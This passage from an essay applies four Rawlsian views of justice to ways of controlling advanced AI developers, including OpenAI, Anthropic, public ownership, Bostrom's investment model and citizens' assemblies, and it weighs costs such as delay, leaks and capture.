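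The proposals for wider control differ in who would gain it. Public ownership would put ministers or a public commission in charge, as Senator Sanders's bill would partly do. A multinational project would put several governments jointly in charge. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes an open global investment model, in which one or more companies develop advanced AI under rules set by a government while people around the world buy shares. He presents it as an imperfect but practical alternative to state projects. Alternatively, a company could stay in private hands while a citizens' assembly chosen by lottery, or the holders of elected seats, made binding decisions about it.

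| Proposal | Who makes the decisions | Who can remove them | Who may compete for the position | Who receives the income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public ownership | Ministers or a public commission | Voters, through their representatives | Anyone, if appointments are open | The public, through budgets or dividends |
| Multinational project | A council of member governments | Each government, for its own delegate | People whom the governments favour | Member states, by an agreed formula |
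| Open global investment | Company directors, within a government's rules | Shareholders, by votes per share | Candidates whom large shareholders support | Shareholders |
| Citizens' assembly | Residents drawn by lot, on listed questions | Nobody during a short term, but parliament can change its powers | Every adult has the same chance | Existing owners |
| Elected seats | Elected members, on listed questions | Voters | Any citizen able to run a campaign | Existing owners |

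A multinational project would still have to choose a voting rule. At CERN, the European physics laboratory, each member state has one vote, although richer members pay more. This treats governments equally but gives a citizen of Slovakia about fifteen times the weight of a citizen of Germany. The satellite consortium Intelsat, founded in 1964, instead linked votes to investment, which treated neither governments nor citizens equally. The American member began with about 61 per cent of the vote.

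### The arrangements compared

The next table applies the four views to each arrangement by its own rules, without extra taxes or welfare payments. To pass on the income view, an arrangement must give everyone a secure and adequate income from AI. The index view column shows whether the least advantaged could easily have more authority and income together. The political liberty column covers systems that help run courts, police or elections, since that view allows private control of a drawing tool. The rows for outside checks, assemblies and elected seats describe a developer that a founder otherwise controls.

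| Arrangement | Income view | Index view | Opportunity view | Political liberty view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Fail: no right to payments | Depends: charitable spending against a very indirect say | Fail: the Foundation's board fills its own seats | Fail: citizens cannot remove the board |
| Anthropic | Fail: pledges, but no right to payments | Depends: pledged money against no public say | Fail: trustees choose their successors | Fail: citizens elect neither trustees nor founders |
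| Founder-controlled company | Fail: profits go to shareholders | Fail: neither a say nor a claim to income | Fail: the founder need not compete | Fail: nobody can outvote the founder |
| Accord and audits | Fail: no payments | Fail: information without authority | Fail: same people in charge | Fail: the company still decides |
| European Commission's powers | Fail: no payments | Depends: on how people value a remote say | Depends: on how governments nominate | Depends: public authority over release, little over behaviour |
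| Public ownership | Depends: on the dividend | Depends: on output and real public control | Depends: on open appointments | Depends: on whether elected bodies direct it |
| Multinational project | Depends: on the formula | Depends: on how distant the council is | Depends: on how governments choose | Depends: on the voting rule |
| Open global investment | Depends: on how many people own shares | Depends: on dividends and small votes | Fail: money helps decide who gets a seat | Fail, unless public rules cover political uses |
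| Citizens' assembly | Fail: no payments | Depends: on what the assembly may decide | Depends: fair draw, same company posts | Pass, if parliament sets and can change its powers |
| Elected seats | Fail: no payments | Depends: on what the members may decide | Depends: on the cost of campaigning | Pass, if votes have their fair value |

A government could fix any failure in the income column by taxing the developer and paying everyone, without changing who has control. Fixing the failures in the last column would require a change in authority, so a developer might find it easier to satisfy the income view, at least while it can afford the payments.

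The founder-controlled company fails on the index view because a small reform, such as a panel with a veto over the riskiest releases, could give the least advantaged some authority while sacrificing little else. A defender of the company could reply that its products are so cheap and useful that poor people would lose more from any delay than they would gain in authority. That is possible, but she would need evidence that a panel would cause such large losses.

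Choosing the citizens' assembly by lottery raises a difficulty for the opportunity view, which normally requires offices to go to the most qualified. But if the assembly's job is to judge whether a risk is acceptable, its members may need no more special skill than jurors do. A lottery would still be a poor way to fill a job that requires technical skill, such as securing the company's computers.

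### Where the views disagree most

Suppose a version of Bostrom's model gives every resident some shares at the start. The country has forty million residents, and the company has a billion shares. Each resident receives ten, and a thousand rich investors buy the other 600 million. Every share pays 5,000 dollars a year and carries one vote. A resident gets 50,000 dollars a year and has ten votes, while the average investor has 600,000 votes.

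This arrangement passes on the income view if 50,000 dollars is enough, and the investors' larger incomes are not an objection as long as their capital raised everyone's payments. On the political liberty view, the arrangement fails when the company's systems run the courts, because it works like an election in which rich people have 60,000 times as many votes as everyone else. Giving everyone equal shares would help only for a while, because people who needed cash would sell first, and once they had sold enough shares, a minority would again control the board.

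The country could instead pay dividends in proportion to shares but give each citizen one vote for the directors, with no right to sell it. Investors might then offer less money, so suppose the residents' payment falls by 5,000 dollars to 45,000 dollars. On the income view, the residents lose 5,000 dollars and gain nothing. On the index view, an equal vote for the board may well be worth that much. On the political liberty view, the residents must have the vote however much income they lose, provided that they can still sustain their basic liberties.

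Bostrom can reasonably reply that his model also includes a government's rules. If those rules let elected bodies decide how AI systems work in courts and police forces, the shareholders would vote only on commercial questions. The model could then be acceptable under the political liberty view, but because of the public rules rather than widespread share ownership.

The assembly in the table is nearly the reverse of this investment model. It satisfies the political liberty view but pays no one. The contented resident would probably choose the shares, and her neighbour would choose the assembly. They could agree on the facts and still choose differently, because the assembly addresses a complaint that the resident does not have.

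Anthropic's trust shows how the opportunity view differs from the political liberty view. A fair competition for the five positions, like the fair draw for ten controllers, would satisfy the opportunity view but give residents no say over the trustees. Letting the public elect the trustees would give residents that say, but if only rich candidates could afford a campaign, the bus driver's daughter would be no closer to office. A country that accepts both views would need public elections and fair access to candidacy.

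### What wider control costs

The most obvious drawback of shared control is a slower response to danger, which counted in favour of unified control. Defenders of the income view would compare the income lost through delay with the income that better supervision protects. On the index view, the delay is weighed against any authority the least advantaged gain from wider control. The political liberty view allows a narrow emergency power where delay would threaten people's basic liberties, but not for purely commercial reasons. OpenAI's committee can halt a release by itself, which shows that control can be shared without slowing an emergency stop.

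Fair opportunity itself adds little delay, since a chief executive who won the job in a fair competition can act as fast as one who founded the company.

Wider control could also make leaks of dangerous capabilities more likely. Suppose each person with access to a model's weights has a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking them in a year, independently of the others. The chance of a leak that year is then about 0.9 per cent with nine people and about 39 per cent (1 − 0.999^500) with 500. This risk is serious on any of the views, since a leak could destroy both incomes and liberties. But control is authority over a model, which people can have without access to its weights. A panel could use test results and sworn evidence to decide whether to release a model, while only nine engineers had access to the weights. Security checks on candidates would be compatible with fair opportunity if they tested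 for real risks and did not simply exclude people with foreign relatives.

Capture occurs when the people who should supervise a company come to serve its interests. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that the prospect of profits could dazzle directors who sit on both of OpenAI's boards. Elected officials may be just as vulnerable if they need the developer's money for their campaigns, and members of an assembly might depend on the company's staff to explain what a model can do. On the income view, capture matters only if it reduces people's incomes. On the index view, it also matters because residents have less authority than they formally hold, and on the political liberty view, it can destroy the fair value of their votes. Capture would breach fair opportunity if officials reserved posts for the company's friends.

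Finally, new supervisors may also be unaccountable. If parliament appointed a safety commissioner for twenty years and nobody could dismiss her, control would move from nine directors to one official. She might be more careful, which could satisfy someone who cares only about income, but the neighbour would have no more say. Short terms and published reasons would help, though very short terms would let ministers put pressure on her before an election. Anthropic plans to divide its board into three groups with staggered three-year terms once most of the founders have gone, which would make a hostile takeover harder but bad directors slower to replace.

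### People outside the society

Rawls's two principles apply within a single society, which he treated as closed for the sake of the argument, so a country could satisfy all four views while its AI systems governed much of life in other countries. If the United States owned half of every developer, voters in Ohio would have some influence over a system that a clinic in Nairobi relied on, but the clinic's patients would have none. Under the two principles, this would not be unfair to the patients.

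In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), Rawls took up relations between societies separately. He accepted a duty to help societies too burdened by poverty or bad circumstances to sustain decent institutions, but he rejected a global difference principle. A Kenyan government might use this duty to ask for affordable access to medical AI, but it would find it harder to claim a permanent share of the profits or a vote on the developer's board. Charles Beitz and Thomas Pogge argued that societies are so interdependent that principles like Rawls's should apply globally. A system that governs benefits and credit in many countries is a good example of the kind of institution they had in mind, so if they are right, all the ratings in the table would need to include its users abroad.

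The ranking of the arrangements might then change. Bostrom's model is open to foreign investors, so a Kenyan nurse with savings could receive dividends that she would not get under American public ownership, although her few votes would have very little influence. A multinational project would help her only if Kenya joined. The European Commission can restrict an AI model in the EU market but not in Kenya's.

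Anthropic's stated purpose is to benefit humanity, which goes beyond anything Rawls asked of a single society. According to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), the company asked 81,000 users in 159 countries what they wanted from AI, and many hoped for more time outside work. The company may take their answers seriously, and it has promised to publish a progress report every year. But answering gave the users no authority, and if the nurse finds next year's report unconvincing, she cannot vote to replace the people who wrote it.
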